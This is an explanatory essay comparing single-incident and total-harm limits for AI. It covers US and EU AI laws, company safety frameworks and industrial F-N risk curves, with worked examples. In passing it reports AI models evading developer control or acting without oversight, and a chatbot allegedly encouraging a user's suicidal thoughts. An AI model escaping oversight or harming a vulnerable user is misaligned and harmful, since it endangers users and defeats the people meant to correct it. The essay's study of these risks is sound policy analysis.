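# Should limits on AI harm apply to single incidents, to total harm or to both?

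## What is the difference between limiting single incidents and limiting total harm?

A harm limit sets how much damage a technology may do, or how likely that damage may be, before someone has to add safeguards or stop using it. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft and nuclear power stations for decades, but limits on artificial intelligence are newer. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a severe risk from their frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose ones) as intolerable. They could define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The commitment also left open whether a threshold applies to the worst harm a system might do in a single incident or to all the harm it does in a year.

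A single-incident limit caps the size of any one harmful event, or the probability of events above a given size. A total-harm limit caps all the harm a system causes in a period, usually a year, however that harm is divided among events. Two Austrian examples from the philosopher Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* show the difference. A train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, and the country observed two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe, since the yearly number had been falling. The train accident would exceed a limit of 100 deaths per event, but not a limit of 300 deaths a year on each form of transport. The road accidents would exceed only the yearly limit.

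Insurers routinely calculate both the largest loss from a single event in a year, which they use to choose reinsurance against a single disaster, and the total of the year's losses. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) works through a four-year record. The first year has one event with a loss of 100, the second has none, the third has two with losses of 500 and 300, and the fourth has one with a loss of 100. The largest loss from one event is 500 and the largest yearly total is 800, so a cap of 600 would be exceeded in the third year if it applied to yearly totals, but never if it applied to single events. The two measures differ here only because the third year had a second event, and they are identical where no year can have more than one.

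The average loss in the same record is 250 a year. Expected harm is a similar average for the future. It is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A system with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 50 people and a separate 1 in 2 chance of killing 4 has 5 + 2 = 7 expected deaths, although there is no outcome in which exactly seven people die.

### Four systems under three rules

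Four imaginary AI systems illustrate the difference. System A causes ten accidents a year, each of which kills one person. System B has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. System C has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 10 million. Each of these three systems has ten expected deaths a year. System D causes 100,000 accidents a year, each of which kills one person.

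Suppose a regulator is choosing between three rules. The first forbids any event that kills more than 50 people. The second allows such events but caps their probability at 1 in 10,000 a year. The third caps expected deaths at 20 a year. The threshold in the first two rules resembles the one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers death or serious injury to "more than 50 people" from a single incident, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

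| System | Expected deaths a year | No event above 50 deaths | At most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event above 50 deaths | At most 20 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten one-death accidents a year | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| B: 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths | 10 | fails | fails | passes |
| C: 1 in a million chance of 10 million deaths | 10 | fails | passes | passes |
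| D: 100,000 one-death accidents a year | 100,000 | passes | passes | fails |

A, B and C get the same result under the total-harm limit. Only A of the three passes the absolute limit of 50 deaths per event, but D also passes it, despite killing ten thousand times as many people as A. D would fail only if its accidents had a shared cause and the regulator counted them as one incident.

C fails the absolute single-incident limit because it could cause 10 million deaths, but passes the probabilistic one because the probability of those deaths is a hundred times below the ceiling. A regulator who dislikes that result can lower the permitted probability as the death toll rises. Some industrial regulators do this with a limit line on a graph of accident frequency against deaths. Read literally, the absolute limit would ban almost everything, because engineers can rarely prove that a large accident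 is impossible. So someone has to judge which accidents are too improbable to count.

The total-harm rule in the table limits expected deaths, which a regulator has to estimate in advance. A rule could instead limit actual deaths, for example by withdrawing any system after its twentieth death in a year. That would work tolerably for D, which would reach the limit within hours. It would do little about B, whose first accident kills 1,000 people before anyone can apply the rule. A third version would cap the chance that the year's total exceeds 50 deaths. For B and C, this gives the same answer as the probabilistic single-incident rule because, as in Homer and Li's example, neither system ever has two events in a year. So "total harm" covers two separate operations: adding up events, which catches D, and averaging over chance, which makes A, B and C look alike.

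One published estimate for AI roughly resembles system D. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the extra harm from cyberattacks in a year if the public can use a model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts what the same kind of attack would cost without AI. The total across all kinds is about $67.9 billion, of which $49.65 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. SB 53 also has a dollar threshold, $1 billion of property damage, but it again applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues warn that $1 billion of expected harm over a year does not amount to crossing that threshold, since most of their total comes from small events that never come near it. The dollar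 figures are uncertain because they rest largely on the paper's own assumptions, including the division between small and large attacks, and leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

### Attitudes to clustered harm

Someone who regards A, B and C as equally bad is risk neutral about deaths, meaning that only the expected number matters to them. Someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, is catastrophe averse. The opposite preference is called catastrophe acceptance. The formal idea goes back to Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) generalises it by comparing risks that have the same average but a different spread. B, for example, replaces A's ten certain deaths a year with no deaths in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining year, which keeps the average at ten. C has the same average but a much wider spread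 than B.

Rheinberger and Treich's smallest example has only two possible victims. The US president and vice-president must attend the same ceremony, and any plane they take has a probability p of crashing. If they share a plane, both die with probability p. If they fly separately, both die with probability p², and exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected number of deaths is 2p either way. Separate planes make it nearly twice as likely that somebody dies but far less likely that both do, and a catastrophe-averse planner accepts that trade-off. The trade-off isn't always attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom they quote, imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. He thought the family should all board the same plane, because that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

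A simple way to quantify the attitude is to raise each event's death toll to some power before multiplying by its probability. With a power of 1, A, B and C each score 10, which is risk neutrality. With a power of 2, A still scores 10, since each of its accidents counts as 1² = 1, while B scores 10,000 and C scores 100 million. With a power of ½, the order reverses. A scores 10, B about 0.32 and C about 0.003. D scores 100,000 whatever the power. A planner who squares the tolls therefore ranks D as worse than B but better than C, which fits none of the three rules in the table.

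People often defend single-incident limits by appealing to catastrophe aversion, but the two are different. Suppose that instead of A, a system has a 1 in 4 chance each year of an accident killing 40. Both have ten expected deaths and both pass a limit of 50 per event, yet a catastrophe-averse person prefers A. Rheinberger and Treich write that such a person considers the second-worst and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst. The limit only separates incidents that exceed it from those that don't, and treats all incidents within each group alike.

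### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The probabilistic rules above are risk thresholds, meaning limits stated as a probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation threshold under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly determined an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

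*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do and serve as a proxy for risk. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the vocabulary has no universally accepted definitions. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework called limits on capability "risk thresholds".

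Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for hacking. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed this in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. An outside examiner can repeat the test, but it doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets are defended. It also doesn't show whether the harm would come from a million small frauds or from one attack on a power grid. A capability threshold therefore becomes a limit on single incidents or on total harm only when someone specifies what form the harm would take.

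Some companies do put numbers on harm, at least in part. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework a score of zero for quantified risk tolerance, partly because the framework attaches no numerical probability to any specific risk.

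Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the accepted amount. Day-to-day decisions rely mainly on the capability threshold, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. In this scheme, the choice between limiting single incidents and limiting total harm belongs to the first step, which a company skips if it starts with the capability threshold.

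### What else a limit has to specify

Besides a number of deaths, a limit needs to specify the kind of harm, the period, the population and the baseline. Each of these choices can change which systems pass.

A limit may cover deaths, injuries or financial losses, and the category of harm may be broad or narrow. The narrower the category, the stricter the limit has to be to keep the overall risk the same. For example, US rocket-launch rules once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which Koessler and colleagues point out is about the same overall.

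The length of the period matters most for rare events. System B has a 1% chance of having its accident in one year and, if the odds stay the same, about a 63% chance over a century. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle of AI companies, but they add that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm from a model that helped with it could fall outside that period.

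Many regulators set one limit on the risk to an individual and another on accidents that kill groups of people. In the US nuclear industry, the individual limit covers people within 1 mile of the plant and the group limit covers people within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so the relevant population may be everyone. Spread evenly over eight billion people, system D's 100,000 deaths a year give each person a yearly risk of 1 in 80,000. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 per plant. D's risk is an eighth of that, so a cap on individual risk can't replace a cap on total harm.

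The baseline is the level of harm with which the rule compares the system. If D drives cars, and the human drivers it replaced would have killed 150,000 people a year, then it prevents 50,000 deaths a year and passes any limit on added deaths. Koessler and colleagues think a limit on the increase is usually the right kind where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. However, the baseline can be hard to choose. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models as baselines, and they warn that absolute risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline moves. If each new version of a system causes ten more deaths a year than the previous one, every version passes a limit of 20 added deaths, but the tenth kills 100 people a year.

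## Which harms do AI laws and company policies set thresholds for?

American AI laws mostly set thresholds by the number of people killed or injured in a single incident. European law covers a wider range of harms but sets no numerical threshold. The big AI companies describe very large harms without specifying whether they mean harm from one event or total harm. None of these laws or companies specifies how probable a harm has to be before it becomes unacceptable.

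### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and most of the other American texts copy it. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

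The incident also counts only if the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or it acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A bridge collapse that killed 200 people because an engineer trusted a model's faulty calculation would not count.

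SB 53 doesn't cap any of this harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls it a "very light-touch approach" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks, and a summary of its risk assessment with each new model. A company that announced it accepts a 5% yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people would probably comply with the law, as long as it described the policy truthfully and followed it.

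California's SB 53 makes a company's own limits enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that this includes violations of the company's own published framework. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, and vague frameworks make that harder to settle.

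SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for reporting incidents that have already happened than for assessing risks in advance. Companies assess the risk of incidents with more than 50 victims, but they have to report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. They also have to report a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if it leads to an injury. The deadline for both is usually 15 days. If a model injures someone while working as its developer intended, the company doesn't have to report it unless the incident was big enough, and of the right kind, to count as a catastrophe.

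### Other American laws and bills

The first version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) was closer to a harm limit. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a weapon or from criminal conduct by an unsupervised model, but the definition didn't require all the victims to be harmed in one incident.

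Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026 that aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on deployment and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also lowers the number of victims to more than 50 and adds the words "single incident". The lower number brings smaller incidents under the definition, but the added words can exclude harm that accumulates over several incidents. Twelve separate attacks that each killed ten people could have met the first definition, since they total 120 deaths, but they would meet the second only if they were treated as one incident.

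Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force. An earlier draft of California's law had broader wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* records that the draft covered more than 100 victims of "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have allowed some related events to be counted together.

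In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk largely followed the state laws but left out "single incident", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a bill that restored the phrase and used California's numbers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

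The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws by including a test of whether a risk is acceptable. Licensed private auditors would judge whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This resembles a limit on expected harm, set by the anticipated benefits. But harms count only if they come from a large single incident, even though the benefits can come from millions of small uses.

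Suppose that each year a model brings $50 billion of benefits, causes $60 billion of losses through small frauds and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The risk of disaster adds $5 billion to the expected yearly harm. The model would pass the test because its benefits exceed that $5 billion, even though its total expected harm of $65 billion exceeds its benefits. An auditor could avoid this result by first subtracting the fraud losses from the benefits, but the definition doesn't require that.

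According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a separate bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would restore what New York removed, a way to keep a model off the market because of the harm it might do.

### The European Union

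The EU's AI Act, like SB 53, has one definition for incidents that have already happened and another for risks that companies assess in advance. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one death or to serious harm to someone's health. The definition also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report these incidents to the authorities.

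"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in this class, a tenth of California's figure. Because it includes reach, the Act's definition fits total harm better than SB 53's does. A model that did a little damage to each of a hundred million users could pose a systemic risk even if no single event were large.

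CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. However, the EU's AI Act doesn't specify how many deaths make an impact significant, or how likely they must be. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and requires each signatory to define what level of risk it accepts. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which gives the EU a stronger power to stop harm than California has, but no fixed threshold requires the Commission to use that power.

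### What the companies count

California and the EU both leave companies to set the actual thresholds in their own frameworks. In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework came first with 34% and OpenAI's second with 33%.

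OpenAI has the clearest definition of harm among the three leading developers. Its threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage doesn't specify a single event, so it could in principle apply to total harm. However, one of OpenAI's criteria for including a risk in its framework is that the harm should be "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta uses the same criterion, which gives priority to sudden disasters over harm that builds up slowly and can still be put right.

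Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe. Under the version that the assessment scored, safeguards should make it "highly unlikely" that users can consistently get information from the model that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. This standard roughly limits the probability that a safeguard fails, not the probability that anyone dies, and it applies to neither a single event nor total harm.

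Google DeepMind's framework links its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It sets no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues its own goals, because Google DeepMind considers the thresholds for that risk exploratory.

xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, much like the thresholds in the American laws. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage through "scaled long-form fraud and scams". Such damage would be the total of many small losses, but Meta sets no amount for it.

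The assessment gave companies very low scores for how they define their risk tolerance. To do well, a company would have to state the most harm it will accept as a combination of severity and probability, and explain how it chose that level. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest got less than 10%. No company scored above 10% on expressing its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Meta received its 10% for hoping that others would improve the quantification of risks, and OpenAI received its 10% for putting a number on severity alone. The scores measure written commitments, which are all that outsiders can hold a company to, but they understate any company whose internal practice is better than its documents suggest.

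Some frameworks also contain a clause directly relevant to total harm. Anthropic's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That may well be true of one company, but if five companies each lower their safeguards for this reason after a sixth releases such a model, total risk can still grow by five small increases. No company's framework counts that combined increase.

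| Instrument | Unit counted | Size | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Single incident | Same as SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | Not confined to one incident | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" |
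| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Single incident | Same as SB 53 | Weighed against benefits, no number |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One incident | One death is enough | None, because it applies afterwards |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Neither, though reach counts | "Significant impact" | No number |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Anthropic | Not specified | "Catastrophic harm" | None for the harm itself |
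| Google DeepMind | Not specified | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" |

The company rows give the frameworks as they stood at the December 2025 assessment.

### Why large single events?

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 opens with findings that give the California Legislature's reasons for the bill. They mention a concern that advanced models could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape control, and they call for alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The findings explain why the law covers catastrophes and large developers, but not why the 51 victims have to come from the same incident.

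Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds for AI may be especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and there is no downstream developer, meaning a company that builds its own product on the model, to hold accountable instead. They are responding to a common objection that a general-purpose model is like electricity, because people can use it in countless ways and its maker can't foresee or answer for all of them. They accept this concern as valid and conclude that a regulator has to choose which effects a threshold covers. The choice could depend on the type and amount of harm, and on whether someone else could still prevent it later.

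I find nothing in that argument which restricts thresholds to single events.

The amount of harm is one of its criteria, and a large total would meet that criterion. A company that runs its own chatbot also has no downstream developer between itself and the user, so half of the paper's condition applies to chatbots even when each incident is small.

Another reason for a special rule about the largest events is that companies may not get a chance to learn from them. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers studied each accident and changed the next design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that irreversible or global harm from AI could remove that opportunity, so companies should plan for it in advance. After the first few small incidents, by contrast, a company can still change its product. This is weaker support for having no rule about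 small incidents, because a company that can learn from them may still need a reason to do so.

Politics probably played a part too, since a high threshold per incident helps to keep a law moderate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 several times to meet opponents' concerns. The changes included removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CSIS observes that across the states, too, the strictest approaches failed and more moderate ones became law.

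### Harm spread over many people

A threshold of 50 victims per incident excludes a product that kills many people one at a time. Deaths linked to chatbot conversations are the best-documented example. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025, other families and users filed seven more suits against the company in California, four of them over suicides.

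The number of people exposed is much larger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have found help in the conversation, so the figure doesn't measure harm. But if the chatbot led one in a million of these people to die by suicide each week, about 60 people would die a year. That is more than SB 53's threshold of 50, though no single incident would have more than one victim.

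Deleting "single incident" from SB 53 wouldn't make the law cover these deaths. A conversation that worsens someone's despair involves no weapon and no escape from control, and encouraging suicide isn't among the crimes the law lists. Dispersed harm is therefore excluded for two separate reasons, and the June draft in Congress removed only one of them.

Supporters of the narrow definition can reply that other laws deal with such harm. New York's amended act states that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes SB 53 as part of a wider trend in which some states also target companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year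 how often they referred users to crisis services.

California's SB 243 addresses suicide among chatbot users but sets no limit on total deaths. It requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean either that more users are in danger or that the chatbot has become better at detecting them. At the federal level, the Future of Privacy Forum counted five major chatbot proposals in June 2026, none of which had become law.

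State chatbot laws may also be less secure than the reply assumes. The June draft would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how companies offer their products. Future of Privacy Forum points out that a chatbot law requiring changes to a model's training could count as either kind. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws.

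Lawsuits are a better answer, at least for chatbots. If 60 families sue and win, the company pays for 60 deaths, so its costs rise with the total harm even though no rule caps it. But each family has to prove that the conversations contributed to the death, which requires knowing which chatbot was involved and having a record of what it wrote. Fraud victims seldom have either. Someone who loses $800 to a convincing email can report the thief to the police, but usually can't find out whether a model wrote the message, let alone which company's model. Suing the developer is therefore rarely practical for losses from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which made up most of the yearly cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated.

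## How do industrial safety rules limit the size and frequency of accidents?

Regulators of chemical plants had to choose between limiting large accidents and limiting total deaths long before anyone regulated AI. Several of them adopted rules that, unlike SB 53 and similar laws, limit how often accidents of every size may happen. The limit is lower for accidents that kill more people. Regulators draw it on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

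### Drawing a curve and a limit line

Suppose a chemical plant can have four kinds of accident. In a million years of operation, it would have 4,000 fires that each kill one person, 500 small explosions that each kill five, 100 large explosions that each kill 20, and 10 toxic clouds that each kill 200. Counting over a million years avoids long decimals. For example, 4,000 fires in that time means a 1 in 250 chance of a fire each year.

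An analyst finds F by starting with the deadliest accident and adding the frequencies of less deadly ones in turn. Only the toxic cloud kills as many as 200 people, so F is 10 per million years at N = 200. Both the cloud and the large explosion kill at least 20, so F is 10 + 100 = 110 at N = 20. Adding the small explosions gives 610 at N = 5, and adding the fires gives 4,610 at N = 1.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per million years | F, accidents with N or more deaths | Limit of 0.01/N | Limit of 0.001/N² |
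|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 4,000 | 4,610 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Small explosion | 5 | 500 | 610 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Large explosion | 20 | 100 | 110 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.025 |

The curve descends in steps from left to right. Engineers draw it on logarithmic axes, where each equal interval multiplies the value by ten, because deaths and frequencies both vary widely. The limit is usually a straight line on these axes. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives its formula as F = C/Nᵃ, where C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and *a* sets how steeply the line falls. Accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer if *a* is 1 (a slope of -1) and a hundred times rarer if *a* is 2 (a slope of -2).

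A plant passes if its curve never rises above the line. The last two columns of the table give the limits under a British line with slope -1 and a Dutch line with slope -2. The imaginary plant meets the British limit at every step but exceeds the Dutch limit at every step, by a factor of 4.6 for fires and 400 for the toxic cloud.

### National limits

Britain's criterion is a single point on the graph. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no frequency.

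The number came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers concluded that, after some improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE took that level of risk as evidence of what society would tolerate from major industrial installations. It warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

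To extend the limit from a single point to other death tolls, such as 10 or 1,000, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed that the point lies on a line of slope -1 on a log-log graph. The point is 50 deaths at a frequency of 1/5,000, and 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the line is F = 0.01/N, where F is the frequency and N is the number of deaths.

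Plants could exceed the British criterion and keep operating. O'Donnell (2009) reported in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. According to its guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements where only the risk of group accidents was high. HSE instead asked operators to make low-cost or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily.

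The Dutch line for hazardous installations, F = 0.001/N², is much stricter about large accidents. Authorities may exceed this orientation value if they give reasons, and according to TU Delft they must also justify the risk from a plant below the line. The Dutch nuclear threshold that Koessler and colleagues cite, 0.00001/N² for 10 × N deaths, is the same line with deaths counted in tens. Both permit an accident with 100 deaths once in 10 million years.

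The Czech Republic has used the Dutch formula for existing plants and a line ten times lower, 0.0001/N², for new ones. Choosing the site and design of a new plant costs less than changing those of an existing one. HSE similarly argues that refusing permission for new homes near a chemical plant costs little compared with rebuilding what is already there.

French planners, by contrast, traditionally worked out how far the lethal effects of a plant's worst plausible accident would reach, then restricted building within that distance, however unlikely the accident was. This approach is close to an absolute single-incident limit and shares its weakness, which is that someone has to decide which accidents are plausible. After an explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, French law added probability to these decisions.

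The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 10 for accidents with at least one death. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, they differ by a factor of 10,000. The British line permits one such accident every 100,000 years, and the Dutch line permits one every billion years. The Czech line for new plants permits one every 10 billion years. Most of this disagreement comes from the slopes of the lines, and the moral case for a slope steeper than -1 is contested. The British figure for 1,000 deaths also depends on extending the line far beyond the only point that HSE chose.

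### Limits for each person, and reasonable effort

An F-N curve doesn't show who bears the risk. A plant could meet an F-N limit while exposing one family next to its fence to a high chance of death, so regulators also limit individual risk. HSE puts the boundary at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Around new plants, the Netherlands limits the yearly risk of death at a home or school to 1 in a million, calculated for an unprotected person who never leaves.

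As with system D, limits on individual risk do little to limit total deaths. In TU Delft's example, a technical fault in a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death each year. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, it can expect one death in a century. If it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year, although no owner faces a higher risk.

HSE concedes that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite". Most industries keep risks well below them, and public concern about a hazard often matters more than individual risk when HSE decides whether the hazard is unacceptable. Most British plants instead work to the rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This rule applies to risks between the intolerable level and the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, which for individual risk is 1 in a million a year. A company whose risks fall in this range must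 adopt any further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE's guidance shows how an inspector could check this. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices. Suppose a new valve costs £2 million and would reduce expected deaths by 0.02 a year for 25 years. Preventing that half a death is worth £825,000, so the valve costs about 2.4 times its benefit. HSE assumes that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit starts at 1 and rises with the risk, and mentions 10 as a suggested maximum. A plant close to the intolerable level of risk would therefore probably have to install the valve, while one with a much lower risk might not. HSE had not settled how fast the ratio should rise with the risk.

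This calculation counts a death in a small fire the same as a death in a toxic cloud. HSE had earlier used an index that gave extra weight to large accidents, but after research cast doubt on such weighting, it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. So although its published criterion concerns single accidents, its decisions about what a company must spend came to depend mainly on total harm. But ALARP doesn't limit that total. A plant with no affordable improvements left can keep its remaining risk unless that risk is intolerable.

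### What the lines imply about total harm

Adding up F for every whole number of deaths on an F-N curve gives the expected number of deaths. An accident that kills five people counts towards F(1) to F(5), so the sum counts it five times, once for each death. For the imaginary plant, F is 4,610 at N = 1, then 610 for the next four values of N, 110 for the next 15 and 10 for the last 180. The sum is 10,500 deaths per million years, or about 0.01 a year. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its death toll and adding the results gives the same total.

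The same method shows the most harm that a limit line permits. The worst plant that still passes has a curve that touches the line at every whole number. Under the British line its expected deaths are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M),

where M is the largest number of people an accident can kill. The result is about 0.075 deaths a year if accidents stop at 1,000 deaths, and about 0.144 if they stop at a million. Each further factor of ten adds about 0.023, and the sum never reaches a maximum. In that sense a line with slope -1 doesn't limit total harm at all. The growth is very slow, though. Even if an accident could kill all eight billion people on Earth, the sum would be only about 0.23 deaths a year.

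HSE seems to have made the same calculation. In its guidance, it converts the British point into an upper limit of 75,000 on expected deaths, which equals 0.075 a year if the unit is deaths per million years.

The Dutch sum does have a maximum. Its terms, 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), add up to about 0.0016 deaths a year however large the accidents can be. Extending the range beyond 1,000 deaths adds only about a millionth of a death a year. Any line with a slope steeper than -1 also has a finite sum, so it limits the expected harm from one plant even though its formula is written only in terms of accident size.

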